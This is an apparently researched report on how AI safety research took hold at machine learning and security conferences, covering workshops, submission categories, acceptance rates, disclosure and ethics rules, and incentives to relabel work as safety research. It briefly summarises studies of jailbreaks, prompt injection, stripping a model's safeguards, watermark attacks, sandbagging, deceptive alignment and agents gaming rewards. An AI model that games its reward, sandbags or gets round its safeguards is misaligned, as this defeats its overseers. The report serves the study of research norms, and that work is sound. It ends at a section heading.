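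A threat model is easier to dispute than the x-risk analysis of 2022, because reviewers can check the attacker's supposed abilities against real systems. But many safety problems have no attacker. A model that gives false answers, or an agent that deletes the wrong files, can do harm even when everyone involved means well. For sandbagging and deceptive alignment, the attacker would have to be the model itself, and researchers disagree about how capable and determined to assume it is.

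Stricter reviewing doesn't guarantee correct results either. Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the 2024 deep learning workshop that leading security conferences, including S&P, were still accepting obviously wrong defences against adversarial examples. He added that a decade of research had not made image classifiers robust even on simple handwritten digits. This is a warning for work on language models, where the inputs are far more varied and success is harder to define.

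### Attacks on chatbots' safety training

Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and researchers at both machine learning and security conferences have studied how that training fails. Security conferences took up the subject early. In May 2023, Wong gave a keynote at the deep learning workshop titled "Adversarial Prompting: Return of the Adversarial Example". Researchers had doubted for years whether adversarial examples were a practical threat. Wong argued that prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards were a real threat, and treated them as the latest stage of a subject that had begun with attacks on spam filters.

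In November 2023 Sahar Abdelnabi, Kai Greshake and colleagues won the best-paper award at AISec, according to ACM (2023). They studied a problem related to jailbreaking called prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in material that an application built on a language model reads. The user is the victim of an injection but the attacker in a jailbreak, so preventing injection means keeping outsiders from giving the model instructions on the user's behalf rather than limiting what the user can obtain.

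The machine learning workshops took up the subject the same year, with Andy Zou's talk and a prize-winning SoLaR paper in which Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues traced the failure to poor coverage of some languages. That explanation suited a workshop on socially responsible modelling, whereas a security workshop would more likely have looked first at what an attacker gained from the failure.

By then the two communities shared a problem but not methods. Lea Schönherr of the German research centre CISPA said at AISec in 2024 that established techniques from adversarial machine learning do not transfer easily to generative models, although attackers can bypass the models' content filters with little trouble.

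In 2025 AISec accepted two papers with "jailbreak" in the title. Hongyu Cai and colleagues at Purdue University re-examined how researchers judge whether an attack has succeeded. Julien Piet and colleagues, most of them at Berkeley, worked on detecting attacks as they change over time. Malware detectors also go out of date as malware changes, and AISec had accepted a paper on that problem in 2023. At the 2025 deep learning workshop, researchers from the Japanese company NTT presented a way to make a model more resistant by merging it with others (IEEE, *8th Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop*, 2025).

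Security researchers have since turned to how deeply safety training changes a model. A 2026 AISec keynote by Alexandra Dmitrienko of the University of Duisburg-Essen is partly about how an attacker can undo a model's safeguards by altering a few critical components inside it, and about recent attempts to make those safeguards less fragile. Alignment researchers ask much the same question when they study whether training changes what a model is disposed to do or only the behavior it shows.

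### Who borrowed whose words

Machine learning researchers were already using security terms such as "adversary" and "attack" when the first safety workshops met, and they later adopted "red teaming" and "prompt injection". Security researchers borrowed terms from alignment much later. At AISec, most of this borrowing happened between the 2025 and 2026 calls for papers, when "alignment", "scalable oversight" and "sandbagging" all appeared.

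A few people had worked in both fields well before that. Carlini edited the AISec proceedings in 2021 with Ambra Demontis and Yizheng Chen, according to dblp's *Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence (AISec)*, and co-organised the NeurIPS safety workshop the following year. Song was on the steering committee of the deep learning workshop in 2018 and also co-organised the 2022 safety workshop. Goodfellow, who was on the same steering committee, had spoken at Aligned Artificial Intelligence in 2017. The new vocabulary at AISec therefore followed years of contact between the fields, and the organisers may have been naming an existing overlap.

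## How did safety become a category for main-conference papers?

In 2020, four years after its first workshop on the reliability of learning systems, NeurIPS added "AI Safety" to the list of subjects that authors choose from when submitting to the main conference. ICLR listed safety as a subject in each of its calls for papers from 2024 to 2027. Both conferences treat safety as a subject area, which helps chairs find suitable reviewers, and neither has given it a track with its own review criteria.

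### What a subject area does

In 2020 NeurIPS told authors to choose one primary area and let them add several secondary ones. The chairs used these choices to find reviewers, but they had other information too. In 2021 NeurIPS reserved the right to use the Toronto Paper Matching System, software that estimates how well a paper fits a reviewer's expertise. By 2023 NeurIPS matched papers with reviewers using authors' profiles on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions. It refused to review a paper unless every author had an up-to-date profile with a list of publications.

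According to the *Important Dates* of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), authors select a primary and a secondary area for each paper. The organisers match papers to reviewers using those areas, the abstract, and reviewers' bids for papers they would like to read. The reviewers then apply the usual scholarly standards of the selected area.

The choice can therefore affect what reviewers look for. In 2019, the NeurIPS list offered "Reinforcement Learning" and "Adversarial Learning" to an author writing about an agent that games its reward, but nothing on safety. A specialist in reinforcement learning might mainly ask whether the agent scored higher than earlier ones, while a safety researcher would ask what it did to get the score. A safety label makes it more likely that at least one reviewer knows to ask how the agent got its score. The label doesn't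 guarantee a kinder review, and authors never needed it to submit, because the conferences also welcomed papers that fitted no category.

### The wording, year by year

The table gives the wording that the two conferences used for the area closest to safety.

| Conference and year | Area | Entries or examples |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 | "Applications" | "Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency"; "Privacy, Anonymity, and Security" |
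| NeurIPS 2020 | "Social Aspects of Machine Learning" | "AI Safety", with the two entries from 2019 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | "Social Aspects of Machine Learning" | "AI safety, fairness, privacy, interpretability" |
| NeurIPS 2022 | "Social Aspects of Machine Learning" | "AI safety, fairness, privacy, interpretability, human-AI interaction, ethics" |
| NeurIPS 2023 | "Social and economic aspects of machine learning" | "fairness, interpretability, human-AI interaction, privacy, safety, strategic behavior" |
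| NeurIPS 2026 | "Socio-technical aspects of AI" | none |
| ICLR, before 2024 | "societal considerations of representation learning" | "fairness, safety, privacy, and interpretability, and explainability" |
| ICLR 2024 to 2027 | "societal considerations" | "fairness, safety, privacy" |
| ICLR 2026, on the papers themselves | "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations" | none |

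The NeurIPS chairs added safety to their list of subjects in 2020 as part of a wider revision. They created a heading on social aspects, moved fairness and privacy there from "Applications", and listed safety with them. They also added entries for continual learning, quantum learning and formal methods.

At the same time, NeurIPS made another change that asked authors to think about social consequences. Its 2020 call for papers newly required a statement of each paper's potential broader impact, including its ethical aspects, as Ofer pointed out in the LessWrong post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to*. The statement had to discuss both good and bad outcomes. The two changes fit a general concern with the effects of machine learning on society better than they fit a specific concern with advanced AI.

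In 2021 and 2022, "AI safety" was the first example in the NeurIPS calls for papers. In 2023 NeurIPS shortened the term to "safety" and put it fifth of six. The shorter term is broader, since it could cover factory robots as well as language models. NeurIPS kept the same wording in a later call, and the conference directory MyHuiban still showed it in April 2025.

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* doesn't mention safety. The nearest of its 21 topics is "Socio-technical aspects of AI", though some safety papers could also go under "Human interaction in AI systems" or the topic that includes reinforcement learning. The omission doesn't necessarily mean that NeurIPS demoted safety, because the new list gives hardly any examples under any topic, and fairness, privacy and interpretability disappeared as well. But a newcomer can no longer tell from the call where a paper on alignment belongs.

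The comparison has a weakness, because the NeurIPS lists for 2019 and 2020 were the menus that authors chose from, while the later wording comes from calls for papers, which describe subjects more loosely. At ICLR, the menu and the call differ. The call at first named five concerns. The 2024 call cut them to three, and the calls for 2025, 2026 and 2027 repeat those three. None of these calls contains the word "alignment", but the area name on papers submitted for 2026 begins with it. The NeurIPS form for 2026 could likewise be more specific than the call.

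### Which papers go into the area

The workshops and the conferences classified safety differently. The organisers of Safe Machine Learning in 2019 treated safety as a set of technical properties of a system, and Krakovna lists even fairness among them. According to ICLR's description of the event, some problems are expected to get worse as systems improve, for example because a more capable system finds cleverer ways to exploit a badly chosen objective. This problem concerns learning algorithms as much as society. An author working on it in 2020 could reasonably have made reinforcement learning the primary area at NeurIPS and safety a secondary one, and a count of papers by primary area would miss such work.

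Papers on attacks already had a category. NeurIPS listed adversarial learning under "Algorithms" in both 2019 and 2020. Attacks were also the largest subject at the 2019 ICLR workshop and a large one at the 2022 NeurIPS safety workshop. The new safety entry therefore mattered most to the smaller group of researchers who studied rewards, side effects or long-term risks.

ICLR's list of areas has no entry for attacks or robustness, so papers on these topics have to go under another label. One anonymous submission for 2026 proposes an attack on neural image compression, which uses a neural network to shrink image files. The attack makes the decoded pictures worse with changes that are hard to see. The paper is filed under "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations", probably because that was the closest label available, though a damaged picture has little to do with alignment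 or society. A single example can't show how common this is, but more papers in this area would not necessarily mean more safety research.

The combined area also means that a privacy researcher may be assigned a paper on deceptive models, and an alignment researcher one on bias in lending. NeurIPS's 2020 list avoided this by giving safety, fairness and privacy separate entries. A combined area could bring the safety and ethics communities into contact by having them review each other's papers, although matching software and bidding probably reduce this effect.

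### Acceptance rates

If papers in the safety area were accepted at a higher rate than others, authors would have a reason to submit borderline work to that area. The two conferences differ in how easily an outsider could compare the rates.

ICLR publishes all submissions with their reviews, including rejected and withdrawn papers, so anyone can sort them by area and compare the results. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2024 Venue Overview* uses these records to report totals for all areas combined. ICLR accepted 2,260 of 7,304 submissions (31%) and rejected 3,438. Authors withdrew 1,655, often after poor reviews. Leaving out withdrawn papers raises the acceptance rate to about 40%, so a comparison between areas has to treat withdrawals the same way in each.

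At NeurIPS an outsider cannot do the same calculation. According to the calls for 2021, 2022 and 2023, the conference published rejected papers only if their authors agreed. The public record therefore leaves out many rejections, and any rate that a reader worked out from it would be too high. The overall figures are available from MyHuiban's *Conference Information*:

| NeurIPS | Submitted | Accepted | Rate |
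|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12,343 | 3,222 | 26.1% |
| 2024 | 15,671 | 4,043 | 25.8% |
| 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |

Submissions rose by three-quarters in two years, but the acceptance rate fell by less than two percentage points because the conference accepted more papers. The number of workshops could not grow in the same way at first, and the acceptance rate for workshop proposals fell much faster. It therefore became harder to get a safety workshop accepted, while the odds for a good safety paper stayed about the same.

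These totals provide a baseline, but they can't show whether safety papers did better or worse than the rest. A small difference would mean little. Silva and Oduro classified about 9% of their sample of main-conference papers as either safety or ethics, which ICLR combines into one area. At that share, the area would have had roughly 660 submissions in 2024, and chance alone could move its acceptance rate by three or four percentage points in either direction. A larger gap could still have an ordinary explanation, such as stronger papers or more generous reviewers.

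An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. The NeurIPS chairs said in each of their calls from 2021 to 2023 that they would run randomised experiments on reviewing. They could send the same paper to two groups of reviewers, with a safety label for one group and a different label for the other, and compare the scores.

### Position papers

Some safety arguments don't fit any subject area, because they contain no new method or experiment. For example, a paper might argue that developers should need a licence to train the most capable models. The main track at NeurIPS emphasises original research and new results, so reviewers could reasonably reject such a paper even if they found the argument persuasive.

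Position papers give these authors another way into the main conference. In 2025, NeurIPS defined them as papers that argue for what should be done, whereas research papers report advances already made. It also expected them to address the field as a whole more than a single area. Reviewers use different criteria for them, but accepted position papers appear in the proceedings alongside research papers, which makes them more valuable to an author's career than most workshop papers.

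ICML also had a call for position papers in 2025, with a deadline of 30 January. Its suggested topics included copyright, privacy, the choice between open and closed models, and the ethics of research. They also included regulating machine learning through licensing, evaluation, disclosure and monitoring after release, all central topics in AI governance. In its announcement of the 2025 track, NeurIPS asked how people could use the field's work for good or destructive ends in government, the military, medicine and law, and which open problems deserved more or less attention. An author could answer that the field neglects existential risk or that it gives it too much attention, whereas the terms of the 2022 x-risk prizes had left it unclear whether a sceptic could win.

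The 2026 criteria are demanding for papers on unfamiliar subjects. NeurIPS expects authors to state their central claim in fewer than three sentences and to convince readers that the topic is of current interest. It warns them not to assume that readers know the subject, because the track is open to many disciplines. A paper on deceptive alignment therefore has to explain the idea to people who may find it far-fetched, which would be unnecessary at an alignment workshop. Arguments that survive this process should be easier for the rest of the field to judge.

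Authors also have to choose the right track. For 2026, NeurIPS has separate submission sites for main-track papers, position papers, and papers on evaluations and datasets. Authors can't switch tracks afterwards or submit the same paper to two, and papers that don't fit their track risk rejection without review. This matters for safety research because a test of dangerous capabilities can plausibly be a research result, a new evaluation or the basis for a policy argument. The number of position papers is also a poor measure of how many safety arguments the conferences publish, since position papers can also be about topics like copyright and research ethics.

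### Did the workshops come first?

At NeurIPS, the early safety workshops came before the safety category. Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild met there in December 2016 and Aligned Artificial Intelligence in December 2017. The conference's 2019 list of subjects had no safety entry, but the 2020 list did. ICLR hosted the Safe Machine Learning workshop in May 2019, but its first call for papers to mention safety could date from before or after the workshop.

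The later workshops came after the category. NeurIPS asked for main-conference papers on AI safety in spring 2022, with a deadline of 19 May, before it hosted its safety workshop with the x-risk prizes that December. The number of safety-titled workshops rose from two to six in 2024, four years after the new entry.

The use of "safety" in main-conference calls for papers has not closely tracked its use in workshop titles. ICLR kept "safety" in its calls, but none of its workshops from 2022 to 2025 had a form of "safe" in its title. NeurIPS announced ten safety-titled workshops for 2026, the year it dropped the word from its call for papers. If either format simply drove the other, the two would probably match more closely.

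At AAAI, a workshop partly served as a category for safety papers. The call on AAAI's *SafeAI 2021* page, for the meeting held online on 8 and 9 February 2021, invited full technical papers of six to eight pages. Its topics included reward hacking, safety standards and scalable oversight, which the AISec organisers did not add to their list until 2026.

The 2022 safety workshop cannot have caused a change that NeurIPS made in 2020. The 2016 and 2017 workshops came before the change, but that does not show they caused it. Both the workshops and the change could have resulted from the growth of the field, or from the wider worry about social effects that produced the broader impact statements. NeurIPS's lists include no reasons for the new entry, so the best evidence would be an account from the people who revised the list in 2020.

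One way workshops could plausibly have had an influence is through their papers, since a safety paper shown at a non-archival workshop in December could go to the main conference the following May.

The other route is people who took part in both the workshops and the main conference. Percy Liang co-organised one of the first workshops, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, in 2016, and as one of the four programme chairs of NeurIPS in 2021 helped decide what the main conference asked for. That year's call put AI safety first among its examples of social aspects, but AI safety had joined the list a year earlier, so Liang's role as chair does not explain how it got there.

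## What norms did the workshops set?

Workshop organisers helped settle which subjects count as safety research, but they wrote few rules on how authors should handle dangerous findings, support their claims or discuss the consequences of their work. Most of the rules they applied came from their host conferences. Security conferences have the strictest rules on harmful findings, which the machine learning workshops did not copy.

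A norm is an expectation, written or unwritten, that people in a field share. Calls for papers show only the written norms. Researchers may follow unwritten ones out of habit, as security reviewers do when they look for a threat model that the call doesn't require.

### Six sets of submission rules

The table compares the rules of six workshops, the first four of them at NeurIPS. Trustworthy Embodied AI (2022) covered robots and other agents that act in the physical world. SoLaR and Safe Generative AI met in December 2024, and ResponsibleFM's *Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models* met in Mexico City in 2025. The other two are SAGAI (S&P 2024), which covered the security of systems built on generative models, and the ICML 2026 edition of Agents in the Wild.

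| Workshop | Maximum pages | Deadline to planned decision | Formal proceedings | Statement on consequences | Ethics or disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy Embodied AI 2022 | 9 | 19 days | No | Explain relevance if there are no experiments on physical agents | None |
| SoLaR 2024 | 5 | 25 days | No | Optional | None |
| Safe Generative AI 2024 | 8 | 7 days | No | None | None |
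| SAGAI 2024 | 10 | – | Yes | Under S&P's rules | S&P's rules |
| ResponsibleFM 2025 | 9 | 4 days | No | None | None |
| Agents in the Wild, ICML 2026 | 9 | 14 days | No | None | None |

All six workshops hid authors' names from reviewers. Their most detailed rules covered work submitted elsewhere. Trustworthy Embodied AI allowed papers also under review at the main NeurIPS conference, but authors had to attach those reviews and a letter describing their improvements, and withdraw from the workshop if NeurIPS accepted the paper. SoLaR took policy papers already formally published outside machine learning, and Agents in the Wild welcomed papers recently accepted at other venues.

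The Agents in the Wild organisers also banned AI-generated papers, although authors could use AI for help. No other event in the table had a rule on this. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for its 2027 security conference allows AI tools and holds the human authors responsible for invented references or results.

Only SAGAI's organisers told authors to meet a set of ethical criteria, and they used S&P's. An entry of "None" means that the organisers added no rules of their own, though the host conference's code may still apply to its workshops. In 2022, for example, TSRML referred its authors to the NeurIPS Code of Conduct.

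### What counts as a safety topic

The organisers of the 2022 NeurIPS safety workshop took its four topics from their earlier paper but widened the fourth. In the paper's December 2021 version, Hendrycks and colleagues called it "external safety" and gave cyberattacks as the example. For the workshop they called it "systemic safety", and their summary on the NeurIPS page adds cooperation and better decisions by public servants.

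Later organisers drew up their own topic lists, and none of those compared here includes systemic safety. Safe Generative AI's ten topics begin with harmful or biased content and include privacy, fairness and overconfidence. The organisers of ICLR's *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) sorted topics into six groups, including interpretability, monitoring a model while it runs, and the safety of agents. They accepted 144 papers, including one on detecting sandbagging and another on an interpretable model for forecasting traffic.

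Most lists are so broad that they exclude little. In the call for the AI4GOOD workshop's *Trustworthy AI for Good* (2026), the organisers encouraged authors to submit even if they were unsure whether their paper fitted, but reserved the right to reject it without review if another venue suited it better.

SAGAI's organisers were stricter, excluding methods of training a model to be aligned and of keeping poisoned data out of training, because many other events already covered them. They wanted papers on the software around a model, such as checks on its outputs or safer ways for it to use tools. A paper on training models to follow human values would have suited the 2022 safety workshop but been off-topic at SAGAI, so as of 2024 the two communities had not agreed on what a safety paper is about.

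### How authors should handle harmful findings

In security research, the main norm is coordinated disclosure, which means telling the affected developer about a flaw before publishing it. USENIX's ethics guidelines for the 2025 conference explain why. Attackers can use a published flaw before the developer fixes it, and they may discover an unreported one on their own. Because a fix takes time, researchers should report the flaw as soon as they find it.

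Authors who want to delay reporting a flaw must explain why waiting is better for users. If they have not reported it by the time they submit, and have no convincing reason, reviewers may reject the paper or send it back for revision. When a flaw affects many organisations, researchers can work through a coordinating body such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

Other parts of the guidelines also apply to chatbot research. Researchers who test a live service, including one that gives access to a company's private model, must consider the cost to the company and the effects on its other users. They should justify any breach of the terms of service. They must also look after colleagues who read disturbing material, such as hate speech, for the research. According to the guidelines, authors should not choose what they want to do and then look for an ethical argument to support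 it, and the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish.

These rules grew out of disputes within the field. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, dates the first papers on the subject to 2009, when researchers argued about whether they could ethically infiltrate botnets (networks of hijacked computers). That debate led to the Menlo Report of 2012, a statement of ethical principles for research on information technology. In a later controversy, University of Minnesota researchers deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without asking its developers.

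Machine learning workshops also accept papers on flaws in products that people use. One of the 144 papers at Principled Design for Trustworthy AI is titled "Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack". A watermark is a hidden signal that lets software recognise AI-generated text. The authors may well have told Google first, but the workshop's rules did not require them to do so or to explain why if they hadn't. Reviewers at a security conference with USENIX's policy would have expected them to address this.

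Deciding what to publish is harder in biology because there may be no developer who can fix the problem a paper reveals. The page for NeurIPS's 2025 workshop on biosecurity safeguards has no rule on what authors should leave out, although one accepted paper described an attack on models trained on DNA. Reviewers could still have raised the issue.

The submission instructions for the Red Teaming GenAI workshop (2024) covered length, format and anonymity, and asked each author to nominate a reviewer, but did not cover disclosure. The organisers were well placed to propose a shared rule, because the survey *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, published in January 2024, had found that AI red teams differed in what they reported, whom they told and what happened afterwards.

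Coordinated disclosure fits language models less well than ordinary software. A company can fix a program with an update, but a jailbreak may work on models from many companies, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Some findings, such as a model's tendency to flatter its users, are not flaws that an attacker could exploit. These are reasons to adapt the rule, and authors could still state in a sentence or two whom they told and when, or why they told nobody.

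### What authors must say about consequences

Disclosure rules cover how researchers handle a particular flaw, while impact statements, which NeurIPS first required of main-conference authors in 2020, cover the possible consequences of the research more generally.

In 2024, SoLaR's organisers encouraged but did not require authors to add a "Social Impacts Statement" on the "potential broader impact of their work, including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", which closely follows the NeurIPS wording. After the series moved to the Conference on Language Modeling, SoLaR's *Submission Guide* (2025) included the same optional clause.

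The Trustworthy Embodied AI workshop had a narrower requirement. Authors with no experiments on physical agents had to give convincing evidence or an explanation that their methods would help make such agents trustworthy. An author could meet this relevance requirement without mentioning any possible harm.

Safety workshops did not ask for more than other workshops. According to its *Submission instructions and review process*, ML4PhysicalSciences, a workshop on machine learning in physics and related sciences, did not require an impact statement or a checklist of standard questions about the paper, but authors could add a short statement that did not count toward their four pages. That is close to what SoLaR asked for, and more than Safe Generative AI or ResponsibleFM did.

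The 2022 safety workshop is the clearest exception, since its organisers offered money for x-risk analyses. An author could still submit a paper without one.

USENIX Security made an ethics section mandatory in 2025. According to Hantke and colleagues, many authors were unprepared, and the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. USENIX kept the requirement for 2026, when each paper needed an appendix of up to one page that considered everyone the research might affect, or justified a different approach. Authors also had to attest that they had read the guidelines, that the team had considered the ethics of the work and its next steps, and that the appendix followed the rules.

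This rule certainly changed what authors wrote, but it is less clear whether it changed what they did. Hantke and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers and 37 review forms from the four leading security conferences, and interviewed 20 junior and senior researchers. The interviewees wanted ethics rules to raise awareness and keep unethical work from being published, but several warned that too many rules would encourage mere compliance, with authors asking language models to write the section for them. Hantke and colleagues think the larger obstacle is that few researchers have had any training in ethics. They also describe an earlier study by Ramulu and colleagues, in which security researchers said they often relied on instinct, past papers and personal experience.

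For 2027, USENIX strongly encourages the appendix but no longer requires it. The organisers expect most papers to use established methods and need little ethical analysis, and they want authors and reviewers to concentrate on work with new or serious risks. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper and can reject a paper on those grounds. The change makes sense if the interviewees were right about compliance, but it makes risks easier for authors to overlook.

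### What makes an evaluation credible

Workshop organisers often invited research on evaluation without setting a standard for the evaluations in submitted papers. ResponsibleFM listed "standardized, reproducible evaluation protocols" among its topics. The Red Teaming GenAI organisers warned that benchmarks go out of date when developers tailor their models to them. Regulatable ML invited work on tests modelled on the EU AI Act's conformity assessments, which involve risk assessments, technical documentation and logs. None of the six workshops in the table required authors to share code, report attacks that failed or state a threat model.

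USENIX's rules for 2026 are much more demanding. Authors must make available the code, data and other materials that reviewers need to check the main results, and acceptance depends on those materials remaining public. Authors can withhold an attack program if criminals could use it before defences are in place, but they must explain the omission, so reviewers know why they cannot check everything.

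Evaluating Evaluations, held at NeurIPS in 2024, was the workshop most directly concerned with norms for evaluation. Its best-known recommendation is probably Wallach and colleagues' advice to treat evaluation as measurement. Many benchmarks start with the questions. Under this advice, someone testing a chatbot for bias would first define bias, then choose questions that fit the definition, and then check that the scores reflect it.

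Wallach co-wrote four of the 29 papers that EvalEval accepted, including one on how to design evaluations and one on why practitioners don't use researchers' tests for demeaning or stereotyped outputs. The recommendation therefore looks like the agenda of an existing group that used the workshop to reach a new audience. Other papers covered more specific weaknesses, such as test questions that had leaked into training data and statistical bias in benchmarks meant to detect social bias.

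Workshops still address evaluation, including two that NeurIPS has announced for December 2026 with titles about the need for trustworthy evaluation. But the recommendation that authors define what their tests measure seems rarely, if ever, to have become a requirement. None of the 2025 and 2026 calls for submissions compared here includes it.

*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024), a paper for Red Teaming GenAI, also argued that red teaming differs from benchmarking. A red team looks for failures that nobody has thought of yet, while a benchmark repeats the same tests so that people can compare models. A low failure rate on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of what a determined attacker would find. This was a useful correction to the workshop's own framing, because the organisers had emphasised red teaming and quantitative evaluation together.

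### Which rules spread

Most of the rules whose origins can be traced started at a main conference and moved to a workshop. SoLaR adopted NeurIPS's impact statement as an optional clause, and SAGAI applied S&P's ethics criteria. ICLR's chairs encouraged workshops to accept short papers so that authors outside the usual conference circuit could take part, and the organisers of Agents in the Wild gave almost the same reason for accepting four-page papers at ICML.

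Main conferences also borrowed rules from one another. The ACM CCS paper template for 2026 refers authors to that year's USENIX Security ethics policy. Like USENIX, CCS excludes the ethics section from the page limit and does not treat approval by a university's ethics board as proof that a study was ethical. USENIX relaxed its requirement for 2027, so authors who submit to both may again face different rules. Hantke and colleagues found that researchers already complained about such inconsistencies, and propose a steering group for the whole community.

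It is harder to show that norms moved from the workshops to the main conferences, and the best cases concern topics. The first safety workshops came before the NeurIPS subject entry on AI safety, but there is no evidence that they caused it. AISec took up scalable oversight five years after SafeAI had listed it, but AISec is itself a workshop, so this is evidence only that ideas travel between workshops and between fields.

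None of the six workshops in the table asked for an x-risk analysis with submissions, but authors could include one voluntarily, for example in SoLaR's optional statement.

### Can a one-day event set norms?

Sceptics can argue that a workshop cannot enforce anything. Reviewers have little time. ResponsibleFM, for example, planned four days between its deadline and its decisions. Many reviewers are also inexperienced. The ICLR edition of Agents in the Wild required applicants to know the subject but not to have reviewed before. Rejection does authors little harm, because they can send the paper to another workshop or wait for the next conference. USENIX could make thousands of researchers read an ethics policy only because a missing section could lose them a publication that matters to their careers.

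Organisers can influence newcomers by choosing whom they meet and what they read. Yoshua Bengio was on the programme of five workshops with safety-related titles between December 2024 and July 2026: SoLaR, ResponsibleFM, Biosecurity Safeguards, Trustworthy AI for Good and Agents in the Wild. Students who attended any of them had a good chance of hearing him, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, talk about catastrophic risk.

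SoLaR's organisers also gave authors a reading list. Their 2024 call attaches 55 numbered references to its topics, including a few duplicates. A newcomer who followed the list might read and cite both a paper on universal jailbreaks and one on anti-Muslim bias in language models. The 2025 list was essentially the same.

The case that workshops set norms is convincing for research topics, because those norms mostly depend on attention. Once enough people hear that reward hacking is a safety problem, they start to treat it as one. The case is much weaker for disclosure, which asks researchers to do something inconvenient before they publish. Organisers could do more to encourage it, though. The AI4GOOD workshop alone had 237 volunteer reviewers in 2026. For many of them, reviewing for a workshop is probably an early lesson in what the field expects of a paper, and they are less likely to ask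 whether the authors told the developer about their findings if nobody has asked them to check.

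## Do workshops give authors a reason to adopt safety language?

Workshops give authors a small reason to describe their research as safety work, and prizes or travel money can strengthen it. There is much less evidence that many authors have done this for a workshop. Safety papers at the main conferences have multiplied since 2020, but much of the growth is in new research on chatbots. No study seems to have tracked whether the wording of individual papers changed to suit a workshop.

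Relabelling means presenting work under a safety term without changing its question or methods. A researcher who moves from image classifiers to jailbreaks has changed the research, so that isn't relabelling. Relabelling isn't always misleading. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses a definition that counts a project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. According to the paper, many safety researchers would probably accept this definition, but in practice they often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. By that definition, a privacy researcher who starts using the word "safety" is describing the work correctly.

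### What an author gains

A safety workshop offers an extra audience to a researcher who has finished a paper on, say, making image classifiers robust to altered inputs and plans to send it to a main conference. The AI4GOOD workshop at ICML in 2026 took papers of two to eight pages and allowed work under review at ICML, at another conference or at another ICML workshop. The organisers of *Lock-LLM*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop on stopping people from copying or altering language models without permission, checked only the relevance of papers that the main conference had already accepted. They planned to announce decisions a week after the deadline and did not require an impact statement.

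A researcher may only have to rewrite a paper's abstract and introduction, and in return gets comments, contacts and perhaps a prize. The researcher may make fewer contacts than you would expect from the guest list. The Lock-LLM schedule, for example, had eight keynotes, one poster session over lunch, and ten minutes for each of the two prize-winning papers.

A toy calculation shows how these gains and costs compare. The numbers are assumptions, measured in hours of the author's time:

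- The author is going to the conference anyway and has a 60% chance of acceptance.
- Adapting the paper takes four hours.
- Making and presenting a poster takes eight hours, but only if the organisers accept the paper.
- Comments and contacts are worth 20 hours of the author's time, or 10 if the paper will also appear at another workshop.
- The poster has no value for the author's career.

| Situation | Calculation | Net gain (hours) |
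|---|---|---|
| No other workshop suits the paper | 0.6 × (20 − 8) − 4 | 3.2 |
| The paper already has a place at another workshop | 0.6 × (10 − 8) − 4 | −2.8 |
| It has a place elsewhere, but adapting it takes one hour | 0.6 × (10 − 8) − 1 | 0.2 |
| It has a place elsewhere, and there is a large prize | 0.6 × (10 − 8) − 4 + 10 | 7.2 |

The prize in the last row is modelled on the $50,000 for x-risk analyses in 2022. If 100 papers had competed for it on equal terms, each could have expected $500, or ten hours' pay at $50 an hour, however the organisers divided the money. But an analysis that met the organisers' conditions might have taken another eight hours, which would turn the gain into a small loss.

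The incentive to relabel a paper as safety work depends on where else the author could submit it. Privacy researchers have little need for a safety label, because NeurIPS has announced two privacy workshops for 2026. Robustness researchers have more reason to want one. Neither ICML nor NeurIPS lists a workshop with "adversarial" in its title for 2026, so a paper on attacks against image classifiers may fit best at an event on trustworthy or secure AI.

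The calculation also shows that authors are most likely to make small changes in wording. They have little to lose by adding a sentence about safety, but new experiments or a serious discussion of risk would take more work than a poster justifies.

The AI4GOOD organisers warn that CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, treats a peer-reviewed workshop paper of more than four pages as published, even if the workshop is non-archival. If the robustness paper had a 25% chance at CVPR and acceptance there was worth 200 hours, an author who submitted an eight-page version to the workshop would lose an expected 0.6 × 0.25 × 200 = 30 hours, far more than the workshop offers. A four-page version avoids the problem.

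### How much credit a workshop paper earns

A workshop paper probably has a little career value, though the calculation gave it none. There seems to be no survey of how machine learning hiring committees weigh such papers, so the evidence is indirect.

Most of the evidence suggests that authors get little credit for workshop papers. Both studies of safety and ethics papers described earlier excluded most or all workshop papers. The AI4GOOD workshop told authors applying for financial aid from its host conference that acceptance was "very unlikely to make a difference". The preprint server arXiv, where most machine learning researchers post their papers, also tightened its rules in October 2025. According to *Attention Authors* (2025), its computer science section now considers review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them following peer review, and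 acceptance at a workshop is not enough. An author with a policy argument about AI safety therefore gets less from a workshop than before.

Some authors still want the credit of a formal publication, which is presumably why Lock-LLM let them choose whether to include their papers in proceedings published by Springer.

People at the start of their careers may value a workshop paper more than a hiring committee does. It could matter a good deal for a doctoral applicant with no other publications. Futurism describes Algoverse, a 12-week online research course whose high-school and college students each pay $3,325 and are expected to submit work to AI conferences. The article does not discuss workshops, but workshops are meant to welcome students with short, early projects.

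Lock-LLM's organisers also hosted the TrustAI Rising Star Award, for two senior doctoral students or recent postdocs who had contributed to the "trustworthiness, security, and responsible use" of language models. Applicants sent a research statement of up to two pages and two letters of recommendation, and the winners received a certificate and a chance to give a talk. A researcher on watermarking or model compression could apply by presenting several years of papers as work on trust. The award gives a stronger reason to adopt the vocabulary than a single poster does, because it affects how young researchers describe themselves.

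### Money tied to a theme

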